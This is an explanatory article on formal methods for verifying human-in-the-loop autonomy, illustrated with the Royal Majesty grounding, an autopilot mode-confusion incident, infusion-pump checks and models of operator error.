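# Formal methods for verifying human-in-the-loop autonomy

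## What does it mean to verify a system that includes a person?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property. Human-in-the-loop autonomy covers machines that act partly by themselves while a person, the operator, commands them, supervises them, corrects them or takes over. Examples include airliners on autopilot, cars with driver assistance, surgical robots, brain-controlled wheelchairs and, more recently, software agents that run on language models. Verifying such a system means proving properties of the operator and machine acting together. This is harder than proving properties of the machine alone, because nobody designed the operator and no manual lists everything an operator might do.

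*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), which concerns human-cyber-physical systems (HCPS), describes automation's impact on operators as comparatively unexplored next to the technical side. It also points to recent attempts to combine models of human behavior with models of machines so that formal analysis can cover both.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles away, in the shipping lane. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

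According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna separated at its connector about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from compass heading and speed without correcting for wind and waves. It chirped for one second, showed the letters SOL and DR on a small screen in the chart room, and marked its outgoing data as invalid. The autopilot, which came from a different manufacturer, did not check for that mark and kept steering by the positions it received.

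As a safeguard, the autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm whenever that estimate and the GPS position differed by more than 200 meters. But both positions now came from the same compass and speed sensor, so they matched almost exactly while the ship drifted west-southwest. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour as a check, but they took the positions from the GPS, so the chart matched the display. Nobody on the bridge noticed anything wrong with the navigation in the 34 hours between leaving port and running aground.

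Not everyone acted reasonably. The second officer never saw the buoy that should have marked the lane but told the captain that he had. He also did nothing when lookouts reported unfamiliar red lights and, later, blue and white water dead ahead. The depth alarm, which the crew normally set to 3 meters, was set to zero. An independent radio receiver, Loran-C, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, and regular checks against it would have exposed the error. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes. The others were poor training, deficient design and the second officer's inaction.

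Still, much of the chain consists of parts working as their makers intended. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that any device using its data would check the validity mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send empty fields, stop sending, or repeat an unchanging position. The industry's data standard had no code for a receiver to report that it was in dead reckoning mode. Neither assumption was absurd, but together they left the ship with a failure that produced no lasting alarm. The NTSB concluded that a systematic analysis of failure modes across the whole bridge system would probably have revealed it.

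### Why trying things out is not enough

Engineers normally look for such faults by running the system in simulators, in experiments with human subjects or at sea. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (2013), a review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, calls these techniques useful but not exhaustive, so they can miss dangerous interactions. Each test follows one path through the system's possible behavior, and its result applies to other paths only by extrapolation.

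The officers of the Royal Majesty were misled by their own sample of GPS failures. They had seen the GPS lose its signal for a few minutes at a time, and the position alarm had usually gone off, so they had learned to expect an alarm when the GPS failed. Their sample did not include a failure like the separated cable.

Formal verification covers every behavior of a model, including those nobody thought to test. But the model is a simplified description of the real system, and the proof applies to that system only as far as the description is accurate. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) ranks four approaches from most to least exhaustive: automatic construction of a correct system, formal verification of a given design, runtime monitoring (a program checks the system against its specification while it operates), and testing. The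 less exhaustive approaches can handle more complicated and realistic systems. The paper recommends using several approaches together.

### A light with two switches

An example from the review by Bolton and colleagues covers the basic vocabulary. Two switches control one light, as on a staircase. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. The operator can flip either switch.

A state is a complete description of the model at one moment, which here means the position of each switch and whether the light is on. A transition is a permitted step from one state to another. In this example, both switches start down and the light responds within the same step.

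| State | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Light | After flipping switch 1 | After flipping switch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | down | down | off | B | C |
| B | up | down | on | A | D |
| C | down | up | on | D | A |
| D | up | up | off | C | B |

Three items with two values each give eight conceivable combinations, of which only these four can ever occur.

A specification states precisely what the system must and must not do. Because most requirements concern order and time, engineers usually write specifications in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing both. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) sets out the operators of the most common one, linear temporal logic. "X p" means that p holds at the next step, "F p" that p holds now or at some later step, and "G p" that p always holds. "p U q" means that q holds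 at some step and p holds at every step before that. These operators can be combined, so G(request ⇒ F response) means that every request eventually gets a response.

Here are two properties for the light.

1. G(on ⇔ exactly one switch up). At every moment, the light is on if and only if exactly one switch is up.
2. G(switch 1 up ⇒ on). Whenever switch 1 is up, the light is on.

The second is what a visitor might believe after using only the switch at the bottom of the stairs.

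Model checking automatically searches all the states a model can reach to see whether a property ever fails. For the first property, the checker starts at A, finds the property true there, and moves to B and C, the states one flip away, where it also holds. From B and C, one flip leads either back to A, which the checker has already visited, or to D, where both switches are up and the light is off, as the property requires. Every transition out of D leads back to a visited state, so the search ends. Because these four states are the only ones the model can reach, the property holds for every sequence of flips, however long.

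For the second property, the same search stops at D because switch 1 is up and the light is off. The checker then prints a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends in a violation: start at A, flip switch 1, flip switch 2. A tester who flipped only switch 1 would never find this violation, however many times they tried.

The requirement F on, "the light eventually comes on", is of a different sort. If the model lets the operator do nothing, the checker finds a counterexample, a loop at A in which the operator does nothing forever. If we add the assumption that the operator eventually flips a switch, the property becomes true, since either flip from A turns on the light. The wiring is the same in both cases, so the guarantee depends on the operator model, a formal description of what the operator may do. Even this tiny system needs one as soon as its specification requires something good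 to happen.

Real interfaces are larger, but the method is the same. Bolton and colleagues describe how Campos and Harrison modeled a medical syringe pump with 54 interface states and checked that a user could get from each state to every other. All 2,862 of these properties were true. Campos and Harrison used a branching temporal logic, which can express that some path to a state exists, whereas linear temporal logic describes one sequence of events at a time.

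In theorem proving, an analyst builds a proof from axioms and rules of inference, with the help of a program that checks the steps and automates the routine ones. For the light, the proof is short. The first property can be restated as "the light is on exactly when an odd number of switches is up". This is true at the start, when no switches are up and the light is off. Every flip changes the number from odd to even or back and also toggles the light, so if the statement was true before a flip, it is true after it. The same proof works for thirty switches wired in this way, whereas a checker that visits states one by one would face more than a billion of them (an instance of state explosion). However, theorem proving takes a lot of expert labor, according to Bolton and colleagues. It is also less likely to reveal behavior that the analyst did not anticipate, because the analyst directs the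 proof.

In controller synthesis, by contrast, the engineer supplies a model and a specification, and an algorithm constructs a controller that satisfies the specification by design. For example, suppose a person controls switch 1, a machine controls switch 2, and they take turns. The specification requires the light to be on at the end of each of the machine's turns. An algorithm could produce the controller "flip switch 2 whenever both switches are in the same position", which works whatever the person does. If the specification required the light never to go out, no controller could satisfy it, because the person can turn the light off before the machine gets its turn.

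### What the operator is there to do

"In the loop" also has a narrower sense. *Principles into Practice*, a British guide to the ethics of military AI, uses it only for a person who takes an active part in every stage of a decision, such as a pilot who identifies a target with the AI system's help and then decides whether to engage. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and can step in, but does not control it from moment to moment. This arrangement is close to what Ferrell and Sheridan called supervisory control in 1967, in which the operator sets intermediate goals and the machine pursues them by itself.

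*A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) quotes an early formulation by Sheridan and Verplank, in which shared control means that "both human and computer are active at the same time", whereas in traded control they take turns. A driver and a lane-keeping system share control when both push on the steering wheel, and trade it when the driver takes over after the system disengages. The moment of transfer is called a handover. A shared system also needs a rule for combining the two inputs, which *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues) calls an arbitration law.

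These roles lead to different proofs. Where a person approves each action, the model contains no transition for the machine's action until the operator approves it, and an engineer can prove "the machine never acts without approval" while assuming nothing about the operator's judgment. Whether the approved actions are safe still depends on which ones the operator approves. Where a person supervises, they may intervene late or never, so a guarantee that relies on intervention must include a deadline for it. The officers of the Royal Majesty were supervisors of this kind, and the NTSB cited research showing that people monitor automated systems badly. In shared control, the outcome of every step depends on both parties, so a proof must hold for every input the operator could give, or the engineer must specify which inputs it excludes.

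The designer chooses the person's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make this point about software agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, where they argue that a highly capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They distinguish five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their "operator" is only the most hands-on of these, whereas in control engineering the word covers anybody who commands, supervises or shares control of the machine.

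### Three questions about the combination

Once the operator is part of the model, most work in the field addresses one of three questions. The first is whether the combined system is safe, meaning that no sequence of machine steps, outside events and operator actions can lead to a state that the specification forbids. The second is whether the machine can carry out a command, which it should be able to determine before it acts. The third is whether feedback during operation confirms the assumptions behind a proof or shows that one of them has failed.

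All three apply to the Royal Majesty. The unsafe combination consisted of a cable fault, a receiver that switched modes, an autopilot that ignored the validity mark, and officers who plotted positions from the same receiver. The command was to follow a programmed track, with an alarm if the ship strayed more than 200 meters from it, but the autopilot could not ensure this once the satellite positions stopped. As for feedback, the NTSB concluded that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared independent position receivers and raised an alarm when they disagreed.

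### Meeting the specification and choosing it

Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, while validation determines whether the specification is the right one, which takes human judgment. For the second property of the light, the checker proved that switch 1 can be up while the light is off, but no search can determine whether the wiring is faulty or the specification reflects a mistaken belief about staircase lights. Similarly, Bolton and colleagues say that violating a usability property shows only that an interface lacks a feature suggestive of good design, and that an expert still has to examine the violation.

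The position alarm on the Royal Majesty would have passed verification, because it was required to sound when two position estimates differed by more than 200 meters, and they did not differ. A better requirement would have been that the main console indicate dead reckoning whenever the receiver is in that mode. In a model of the bridge, this requirement fails within a few steps: the cable separates, the receiver switches to dead reckoning, the validity mark changes, and the console display stays the same. But the checker finds this sequence only if the modeler has allowed for a broken cable and has described the autopilot as STN Atlas built it, not as Raytheon's engineers imagined it. An invalid model can hide real problems or produce problems that the real system does not have.

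A specification can fail to capture what its writers intended. An autonomous car needs more than a "no collisions" rule because, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues observe, the safest way to merge onto a highway is to wait until no other vehicle is near, which is impractical on a busy road. The error can also be in the notation. In a running example from Tumova and colleagues, a robot is supposed to avoid an epoxy floor. The printed formula is ¬G epoxy, "it is not the case that the robot is always on the epoxy", but the intended condition is G ¬epoxy, "the robot is always off the epoxy". Since the robot starts at its charger, away from the epoxy, it satisfies the printed formula from the first moment, and a model checker would report no violation even if the robot then spent the rest of the day on that floor.

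Assumptions about people also need validating. Assume-guarantee reasoning, a common technique, proves that a system behaves correctly provided that its input satisfies a stated condition. In a human-in-the-loop system, much of that input comes from the operator. If the operator breaks the condition, the proof remains correct but no longer applies. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that people grow less cautious with a machine as they get used to it, cutting corners and passing closer to obstacles, so a condition that described the operator accurately in the first week may be false a year later.

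## Can an operator lose track of what the automation is doing?

For most of their voyage, the officers of the Royal Majesty believed the GPS receiver was using satellites, but it had switched to dead reckoning. This is an example of mode confusion. A mode is a condition of a machine that determines how it behaves, and mode confusion arises when the machine is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes mode confusion as a rich source of automation surprises, in which a system behaves differently from what its operator expects.

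With model checking, an analyst can search a model of the interface for features likely to confuse the operator, or add a model of the operator's beliefs and search for states in which those beliefs are wrong.

### Checking the interface without the person

An interface is a state machine, like the light with two switches. Each state specifies what the device is doing and what it shows, and each button press, timeout or internal event is a transition. The model allows every press that the device would accept, in any order, so the analyst does not need to describe how the operator behaves.

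Requirements about what a user could do need the branching temporal logic mentioned earlier, which puts A ("on every path from here") or E ("on at least one path from here") before the operators G, F and X. AG p means that p holds in every state the device can reach, and EF p means that some sequence of steps leads to a state where p holds.

Bolton and colleagues list four families of such requirements and credit them to José Campos and Michael Harrison. In *Formally Verifying Interactive Systems*, Campos and Harrison use only three of them, and the task-related family appears as part of another researcher's scheme. Each family has typical patterns, which an analyst fills in with the states and actions of a particular device.

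| Family | Typical question | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Can the user get from state x to state y? | AG(state = x ⇒ EF state = y) |
| Visibility | Does action a always lead to visible feedback? | AG(action = a ⇒ AF feedback) |
| Task-related | Can the user achieve goal g from where the task begins? | AG(start ⇒ EF g) |
| Reliability | Does action a always have effect e in mode m? | AG(mode = m ⇒ AX(action = a ⇒ e)) |

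The task-related pattern has the same form as the reachability pattern, but its goal comes from a description of the user's work.

Campos and Harrison, in *Interaction Engineering Using the IVY Tool*, applied patterns like these to the Graseby 9500, the syringe pump mentioned earlier. A nurse or anesthetist sets up the pump, which then injects drugs over hours or days, partly on the patient's demand. The model has 54 states and 11 actions, nine by the user and two internal to the pump (a lock and a timeout). They found that every state can be reached from every other, so no sequence of button presses can leave the user stuck in one part of the interface.

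They also used the checker to measure effort, by giving it a false property to prove. When the property is that no sequence of actions leads from "on" to some other state, the counterexample is a shortest route to that state. The state farthest from "on" was five actions away.

The most interesting result came from a pattern for undoing an action. Pressing start usually reverses the effect of pressing stop. But if the infusion is suspended and the user presses stop and then start, the pump starts infusing instead of returning to its suspended state. Campos and Harrison call this a potential usability problem, and an evaluator could test this sequence with nurses.

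It can be more directly worrying when a display fails to show what the automation is doing. Bolton and colleagues describe a check on an infusion pump whose display had three messages to indicate that it was delivering medication. The property required one of these messages to appear on the top line if and only if the pump was infusing. It failed because pressing a function key during an infusion could replace the top line with something else. A nurse who glanced at the top line would then see no sign that the drug was flowing.

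Other checks look for design features that tend to produce mode confusion. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues listed about fifteen, including mode changes without any action by the operator. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) examined ambiguities that affect drivers. It found 52 transitions that violated at least one property about how clearly the system communicates its internal state, and 23 transitions where the specification did not determine a single behavior, so two systems built from it could respond differently.

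Interface checks scale fairly well because the model omits the user and most of the machine. In *Modelling and analysing the interactive behaviour of an infusion pump*, Campos and Harrison (2011) built a later model from a manual and a simulation of the device, and they argue that the method can handle such devices. According to Bolton and colleagues, the main obstacles to wider use are that interface designers do not normally write formal models and that temporal-logic properties are hard to write correctly. Campos and Harrison's tool, IVY, addresses the second obstacle by generating the formulas from patterns.

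### Two states behind one display

Suppose an attendant in a control room operates a freight door with a single button. Pressing the button stops a moving door and sends a stopped door in the direction opposite to its last movement. The door also stops by itself when fully open or fully closed. The attendant cannot see the door, only a one-word display.

| State | Display | After pressing the button | After reaching the end |
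|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stopped after closing (start) | STOPPED | 2 | – |
| 2. Opening | OPENING | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Stopped after opening | STOPPED | 4 | – |
| 4. Closing | CLOSING | 1 | 1 |

States 1 and 3 have the same display, but the button opens the door from state 1 and closes it from state 3. A checker can find this problem without a model of the attendant by searching for two reachable states that have the same display but respond differently to the same button.

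It cannot show whether the ambiguity will confuse anybody. An attendant who understands the rule and saw the last movement on the display knows which way the door will go next, but one who has just come on shift does not. To find out what goes wrong when an attendant holds a particular belief, the analyst has to write that belief down.

Suppose the attendant believes that pressing the button at STOPPED always opens the door. This belief is a small state machine with one stopped state, where the real door has two. The checker runs both machines on the same events and compares them after each step. The door starts in state 1. It is opening after one press and stopped after a second, as the attendant expects, so the attendant's experience so far supports the belief. After a third press, the door is closing while the attendant expects it to be opening, and these three presses are the counterexample.

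A better display would show which way the next press will move the door. Alternatively, separate buttons for opening and closing would make the attendant's simple belief nearly correct.

### An autopilot and its pilot's beliefs

Rushby applied this method to an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain dialed in that altitude, which armed "altitude capture", a function that ends the climb at the selected altitude. A separate setting, the pitch mode, determines how the aircraft climbs, for example by holding a chosen vertical speed or a chosen airspeed.

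When the aircraft nears the selected altitude, the autopilot automatically enters a pitch mode for leveling off. At the same moment it disarms altitude capture, because the leveling mode now handles the capture. In the simulator, the captain adjusted the vertical speed wheel a tenth of a second after this switch. That put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode with altitude capture disarmed, so nothing limited the climb. As the aircraft passed through its assigned altitude at about 4,000 feet per minute, the captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet, in airspace that might have been assigned to another aircraft.

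Rushby's model of the autopilot has only two variables, the pitch mode and whether capture is armed. Its rules cover the pilot's buttons and two outside events, coming near the selected altitude and reaching it. The pilot's mental model has a single variable, whether the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. In the mental model, the capture button turns this variable on or off, and reaching the altitude turns it off. Coming near the altitude has no effect.

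The two models do not have to match in every detail, since a useful mental model leaves things out. Rushby therefore had to state what agreement means. The autopilot will stop the climb if capture is armed or if the aircraft is already leveling off, so the condition is:

G(pilot expects a limit ⇔ capture armed or leveling mode)

A program called Murφ then tried the rules in every order and reported the following sequence after 0.24 seconds.

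| Event | Capture | Pitch mode | Pilot expects a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | disarmed | vertical speed | no |
| Pilot presses the capture button | armed | vertical speed | yes |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | disarmed | leveling | yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | disarmed | vertical speed | yes |

In the last row the pilot expects a limit and there is none, which is what happened in the simulator.

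The model contains no speeds or altitudes, and it allows impossible sequences, such as arriving at an altitude before coming near it. This is acceptable for safety properties because the extra behavior can cause false alarms but cannot hide a real violation. A more important question is whether the rules describe the actual autopilot. Rushby says he does not know whether they do, and he presents the analysis as a demonstration of the method.

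Leveson and Everett Palmer, who had examined the same incident by hand, proposed fixing the design by leaving capture armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold. Rushby made this change and ran the search again. It found that a pilot who selects altitude hold during the climb now disarms capture without expecting to. Rushby changed that rule back, and a third search showed that pressing the capture button during leveling disarms capture but does not stop the aircraft from leveling off. After he made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, the search covered all seven reachable states and found no disagreement. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might interfere with other goals, but they did not report the problem with altitude hold in their manual analysis.

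Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that can flip the pilot's belief at any moment, which produced many violations. He then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and had the pilot update the belief from the light before every action. The pilot's belief then matched the autopilot's state after every pilot action, which is when the pilot needs to predict what will happen.

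### When is a mental model good enough?

In 2002, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann proposed three conditions for judging whether a user model, together with the interface, is adequate. Each condition requires that the machine and the user model never reach certain states when they run side by side.

- In an error state, the user model indicates one mode while the machine is in another. The third press of the freight-door button leads to such a state.
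- In a blocking state, the machine offers a transition that the user model lacks. An attendant who does not know that a press stops a moving door has a model with this defect.
- In an augmenting state, the user model contains a transition that the machine does not offer.

Bolton and colleagues recount a telephone example by Jan Bredereke that fits the third condition. A caller puts somebody who needs help on hold and dials the emergency number. The caller then wants to put the emergency operator on hold to pass on some advice, as call waiting normally allows. But the telephone system does not let anyone put an emergency number on hold, so the caller cannot get back to the first person.

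Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, define a related requirement, which they call full control. They divide the events that a user can notice into commands, which the user issues, and observations, which the machine produces. A mental model allows full control if two conditions hold after every sequence of events that both the machine and the model permit:

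commands in the model = commands the machine accepts

observations in the model ⊇ observations the machine can produce

The commands must match exactly, so the user neither misses an option nor tries one that does not exist. The mental model may include observations that never occur, because expecting them does no harm here. To test the model, a checker runs it in parallel with the machine and searches for a pair of states that violates either condition.

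The example, from Heymann and Degani, is the semi-automatic transmission of a large vehicle. It has eight states: three gears in the low range, two in medium and three in high. The driver changes range by pushing a lever up or pulling it down. Within a range, the gears shift automatically, and the driver can hear them shift. Pushing the lever up from low normally shifts the transmission to medium, but from the third low gear it shifts straight to high.

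A driver might think of this machine as having just three states: low, medium and high. That model does not allow full control, because it does not specify whether pushing the lever up from low leads to medium or high. The driver may therefore assume the vehicle is in high, where the lever can only go down, when it is in medium, where the lever can go both ways.

### Computing the smallest adequate model

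Combéfis and Pecheur also show how to construct the smallest model that does allow full control. The idea is to merge machine states that the user never needs to tell apart. For the transmission, the calculation goes like this:

1. Group the states by the commands they accept. This gives the three ranges.
2. Separate states from which the same command leads to different groups. Pushing up from the third low gear leads to high and from the other two to medium, so the third low gear gets a group of its own.
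3. Do the same for observations that both states allow. An upshift from the second low gear leads to the third, while an upshift from the first leads to the second. Since the second and third are now in different groups, the first and second have to be separated too.
4. Stop when no group needs splitting.

The result has five states, one for high, one for medium and three for low. In Bolton, Degani and Palanque's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Formal Methods in Human-Machine Interaction (Formal H)* (2012), Combéfis and Pecheur conclude that a driver in low has to pay attention to every gear shift. With a gear indicator, the driver would not have to count shifts by ear.

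No such model exists if a command can lead to either of two states that accept different commands and the user can't tell them apart from what they observe. The tool then prints a sequence of events that exposes the problem. Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues tried a second way of computing the model in *Learning system abstractions for human operators*, using a learning algorithm that proposes candidate models and corrects them by checking them against the machine. Neither method was clearly better across their examples.

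Full control can be too weak a requirement. The freight door accepts a press in every state, so a mental model with a single state, "the button always works", meets the definition even though it doesn't predict which way the door will move. Combéfis and Pecheur therefore let the analyst specify operating modes that the user must be able to tell apart. If these are opening, closing and stopped, states 1 and 3 can no longer be merged, because a press leads from them to different modes. The smallest model then has four states, as many as the door itself, so the attendant cannot safely ignore the difference between any two of the door's states.

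It can also demand too much, because the user has to know every command, even those irrelevant to their work. Combéfis and Pecheur were exploring a variant limited to the commands a user's tasks require. Experience with a realistic autopilot model led to another extension. *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, by Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, develops models with information attached to states as well as events.

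Rushby suggests that if even the simplest adequate model of a system has many states, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably. He also proposes comparing an instruction manual with the machine it describes, or a pilot's model of one aircraft with the behavior of another, to see what retraining should cover.

### A correct display that nobody reads

The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty would have passed a visibility check, since its own screen showed "DR" until the ship ran aground. The autopilot's display in the NASA simulator was also correct. One window went blank when capture disarmed and another showed the new pitch mode, but the captain's hand moved a tenth of a second later, before anyone could have read the change and reacted.

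Rushby's proof about the forgetful pilot holds for a pilot who checks the light before every action, but the model cannot show that a busy pilot will do so. He acknowledges that the method does not address excessive demands on attention or an operator who fails to recall the right mental model. Combéfis and Pecheur likewise assume a user who follows the mental model exactly. To cover what operators actually do, including their mistakes, a model must represent their behavior as well as their beliefs.

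The belief models are also uncertain. Analysts can take them from training materials or interviews, but Bolton and colleagues cite Donald Norman's observation that real mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard for people to "run" in their heads. Denis Javaux made his model imperfect on purpose, starting with everything an operator needs to know about an autopilot and letting the rarely used parts fade, as they might in memory. The resulting model led to mode confusion under rare operating conditions. Rushby argues that a plausible belief is enough for finding error-prone designs, even if no particular pilot holds it. That is reasonable, but a search that finds no disagreement rules out surprises only for the beliefs that the analyst wrote down.

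Some researchers therefore treat the checker's findings as possible problems to investigate. In Bolton and colleagues' proceedings, Bass and her coauthors describe starting with a very approximate model and looking for an anomaly, such as an aircraft that climbs while the pilot believes it is descending. They refine the model until the anomaly either disappears or becomes a realistic scenario, which they then try to reproduce in a high-fidelity simulation. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined the two techniques in a similar way to look for automation surprises early in design.

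## How is human behavior put into a formal model?

Operator models describe what an operator does, unlike belief models, which describe what the operator expects. Researchers build operator models in four main ways, and what a proof establishes depends on which one they use. The table uses the example of a hospital pump that should deliver only the prescribed medication.

| Operator model | What the modeled operator may do | What a proof about the pump would mean |
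|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Anything the controls allow, at any time | No sequence of button presses by anybody leads to a wrong dose |
| Task | Follow the procedure, with at most a set number of slips | The dose is right if the nurse makes no more slips than that |
| Cognitive | Whatever follows from stated rules about memory and attention | The dose is right for every nurse who fits those rules |
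| Probabilistic | Each action with a stated probability | The dose is right with at least a certain probability, if the stated probabilities are accurate |

### An operator who may do anything

The worst-case model is the easiest to write, because it requires no knowledge of people. Bolton (2010), in *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling, Erroneous Human Behavior Generation, and Formal Methods*, built one for the Baxter Ipump, which lets patients give themselves pain medication within limits that a nurse programs. One of the limits is a minimum delay between doses. If the delay were zero, patients could dose themselves continuously, so Bolton checked this property:

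G ¬(delivering ∧ self-dosing mode ∧ delay = 0)

Bolton's first model followed the real device closely. The checker took more than a day to convert the model into its internal format, then ran out of memory. Bolton removed the security code, the choice of units, the alerts and most of the treatment settings, leaving little more than the dose and the delay. The checker then proved the property in 129 seconds, after covering 78.8 billion states. The proof holds for a confused nurse and for a malicious visitor, but it applies to a much simpler pump than the Ipump.

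A worst-case model, in which the operator may do anything, is not useful for checking the property "the pump delivers what the doctor prescribed". The operator may enter the wrong dose, and a pump that does not know the prescription cannot prevent it. The property therefore fails, and the designer learns nothing from the counterexample. To find out whether the design helps a competent nurse, the analyst has to specify what a competent nurse does.

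### Turning a procedure into a state machine

Human factors engineers already describe procedures as task models, in which large activities break down into smaller ones and finally into single actions. Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass (2011), in *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models*, present a notation for such models and a program that translates them into the input language of a model checker. In the pump studies, setting the delay looks like this:

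- **Set the delay.** This activity starts when the display asks for the delay and is complete when the display moves on. It consists of the next two activities, in that order.
- **Change the value.** The nurse starts this if the displayed value differs from the prescription, repeats it while the two differ, and is finished when they match. It consists of pressing buttons that change a digit, move the cursor or clear the value.
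- **Accept the value.** The nurse presses enter.

The translator turns every activity and action into a small state machine with three states: ready, executing and done. An activity can leave the ready state only when its parent activity is executing and its turn has come. Its own conditions then determine its next state. For instance, if the displayed delay is already correct, "change the value" goes directly from ready to done.

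Bolton replaced the worst-case operator in the simplified pump model with a task model of this kind and proved the zero-delay property again. The number of states fell by 98 percent, to 1.5 billion, because a nurse who follows the procedure reaches fewer of them. But the check took 10.6 hours instead of 129 seconds. The translated task model added 48 variables to track the nurse's place in the procedure, which probably explains much of the slowdown.

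### Generating the slips automatically

A task model describes correct behavior, but people make mistakes. Analysts can add errors by hand, but they will include only those they think of. In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass generate errors from the task model itself. They draw on psychologist James Reason's concept of a slip, an error that a person who knows how to do a task makes because their attention fails. In the model, a slip is a change of state that happens even though the condition for it is false.

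| Change of state | Correct when | As a slip |
|---|---|---|
| Ready → executing | The activity is needed and not yet complete | Commission: doing something inappropriate |
| Ready → done | The goal has already been met | Omission: skipping the activity |
| Executing → executing | The activity needs repeating | Repetition: doing it again needlessly |
| Executing → done | The goal has been met | Omission: stopping too early |

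A counter records the slips, and the analyst sets a maximum. With no maximum, the modeled nurse could slip at every step and would be almost as unpredictable as the worst-case operator.

Bolton and Bass tried this on a pump with three settings: the dose, the delay and an hourly limit. To keep the model small, they represented each value only as correct or incorrect. The property required all three values to match the prescription whenever the pump delivers medication.

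| Design | Slips allowed | Property | States visited | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | holds | 4.1 million | 2 min 46 s |
| Original | 1 | fails | 1.6 million | 1 min 10 s |
| Pump requires a review | 1 | holds | 43.0 million | 23 min 41 s |
| Procedure requires a review | 1 | holds | 44.5 million | 30 min 14 s |
| Pump requires a review | 2 | fails | 85.9 million | 24 min |
| Procedure requires a review | 2 | fails | 5.5 million | 1 min 55 s |

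In the one-slip counterexample, the nurse sets the dose correctly, presses enter at the delay screen without changing the value, sets the hourly limit and starts the treatment. The pump then runs with a delay that nobody prescribed.

Bolton and Bass tested two remedies. A manufacturer could program the pump not to start until the nurse has reviewed the settings, or a hospital that cannot alter the pump could train its nurses to review them every time. Both remedies withstand any single slip in the model. When two slips are allowed, the modified pump fails if the nurse overlooks the delay during both programming and review, while the modified training fails if the nurse overlooks it once and then starts the treatment without a review. A nurse in a hurry might well skip the review, so I would not treat the remedies as equivalent merely because both withstand one slip.

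The first counterexamples with two slips were less believable, because in them the nurse mistook the delay screen for the start screen. Bolton and Bass removed that slip from the model and reran the checks, which produced the failures in the table. They saw no obvious way to prevent these failures.

The method covers slips but not what Reason calls mistakes, in which a person does the wrong thing on purpose because they misunderstand the task. The modeled nurse also cannot abandon a task or start it over. If a slip leads to a point where no step of the procedure applies, the model gets stuck, while a real nurse would try something.

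An earlier method, described in Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012), *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, altered individual actions instead of whole activities. The two methods found different problems, so *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior*, by Bolton, Molinaro and Houser, combined them and added delays and misremembered values. The pump with a compulsory review still withstood any single error from this larger set. The check took just under three hours.

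They also modeled the procedure by which an Apache helicopter crew identifies a target, gets clearance by radio and fires. In the model, a crew that made no errors never fired on friendly forces. The analysts then allowed errors at one point of the procedure at a time. They ran 56 checks, which took about 34 hours, and found 39 errors that could lead to friendly fire. In one group of these errors, the pilot remembers the wrong location and gets clearance to fire there instead of at the target, which matches the pattern of real incidents. The analysts could not test the other errors because they had no helicopter.

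A designer cannot tell from a list of 39 possible errors which to fix first, because the checker treats them all alike. To rank them, the designer needs either an explanation of why people make errors or an estimate of how often they make them.

### Errors that follow from memory and attention

Cognitive models supply the explanation. The analyst writes down rules about how people think, and the errors follow from the rules.

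A model of a cash machine customer might have two rules: the customer takes any available action that brings them closer to getting cash, and they may leave once they have it. If the machine hands out the money before returning the card, a model checker finds a sequence in which the customer takes the money and leaves without the card. This error follows from the two rules, so it doesn't have to be added to the model separately. If the machine pays out only after the customer has taken the card, this sequence is no longer possible. The proof then covers every customer who follows the two rules, but it doesn't cover other errors, such as dropping the card on the way out.

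Bolton and Bass see the main strength of such models as helping to explain why an error occurs. However, the analyst has to build in the mechanism behind each error, using techniques that few human factors or systems engineers know. Larger cognitive architectures, general computer models of human thinking, can represent more complicated decisions. But Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, found that the resulting models lack the concise mathematical form that controller synthesis needs.

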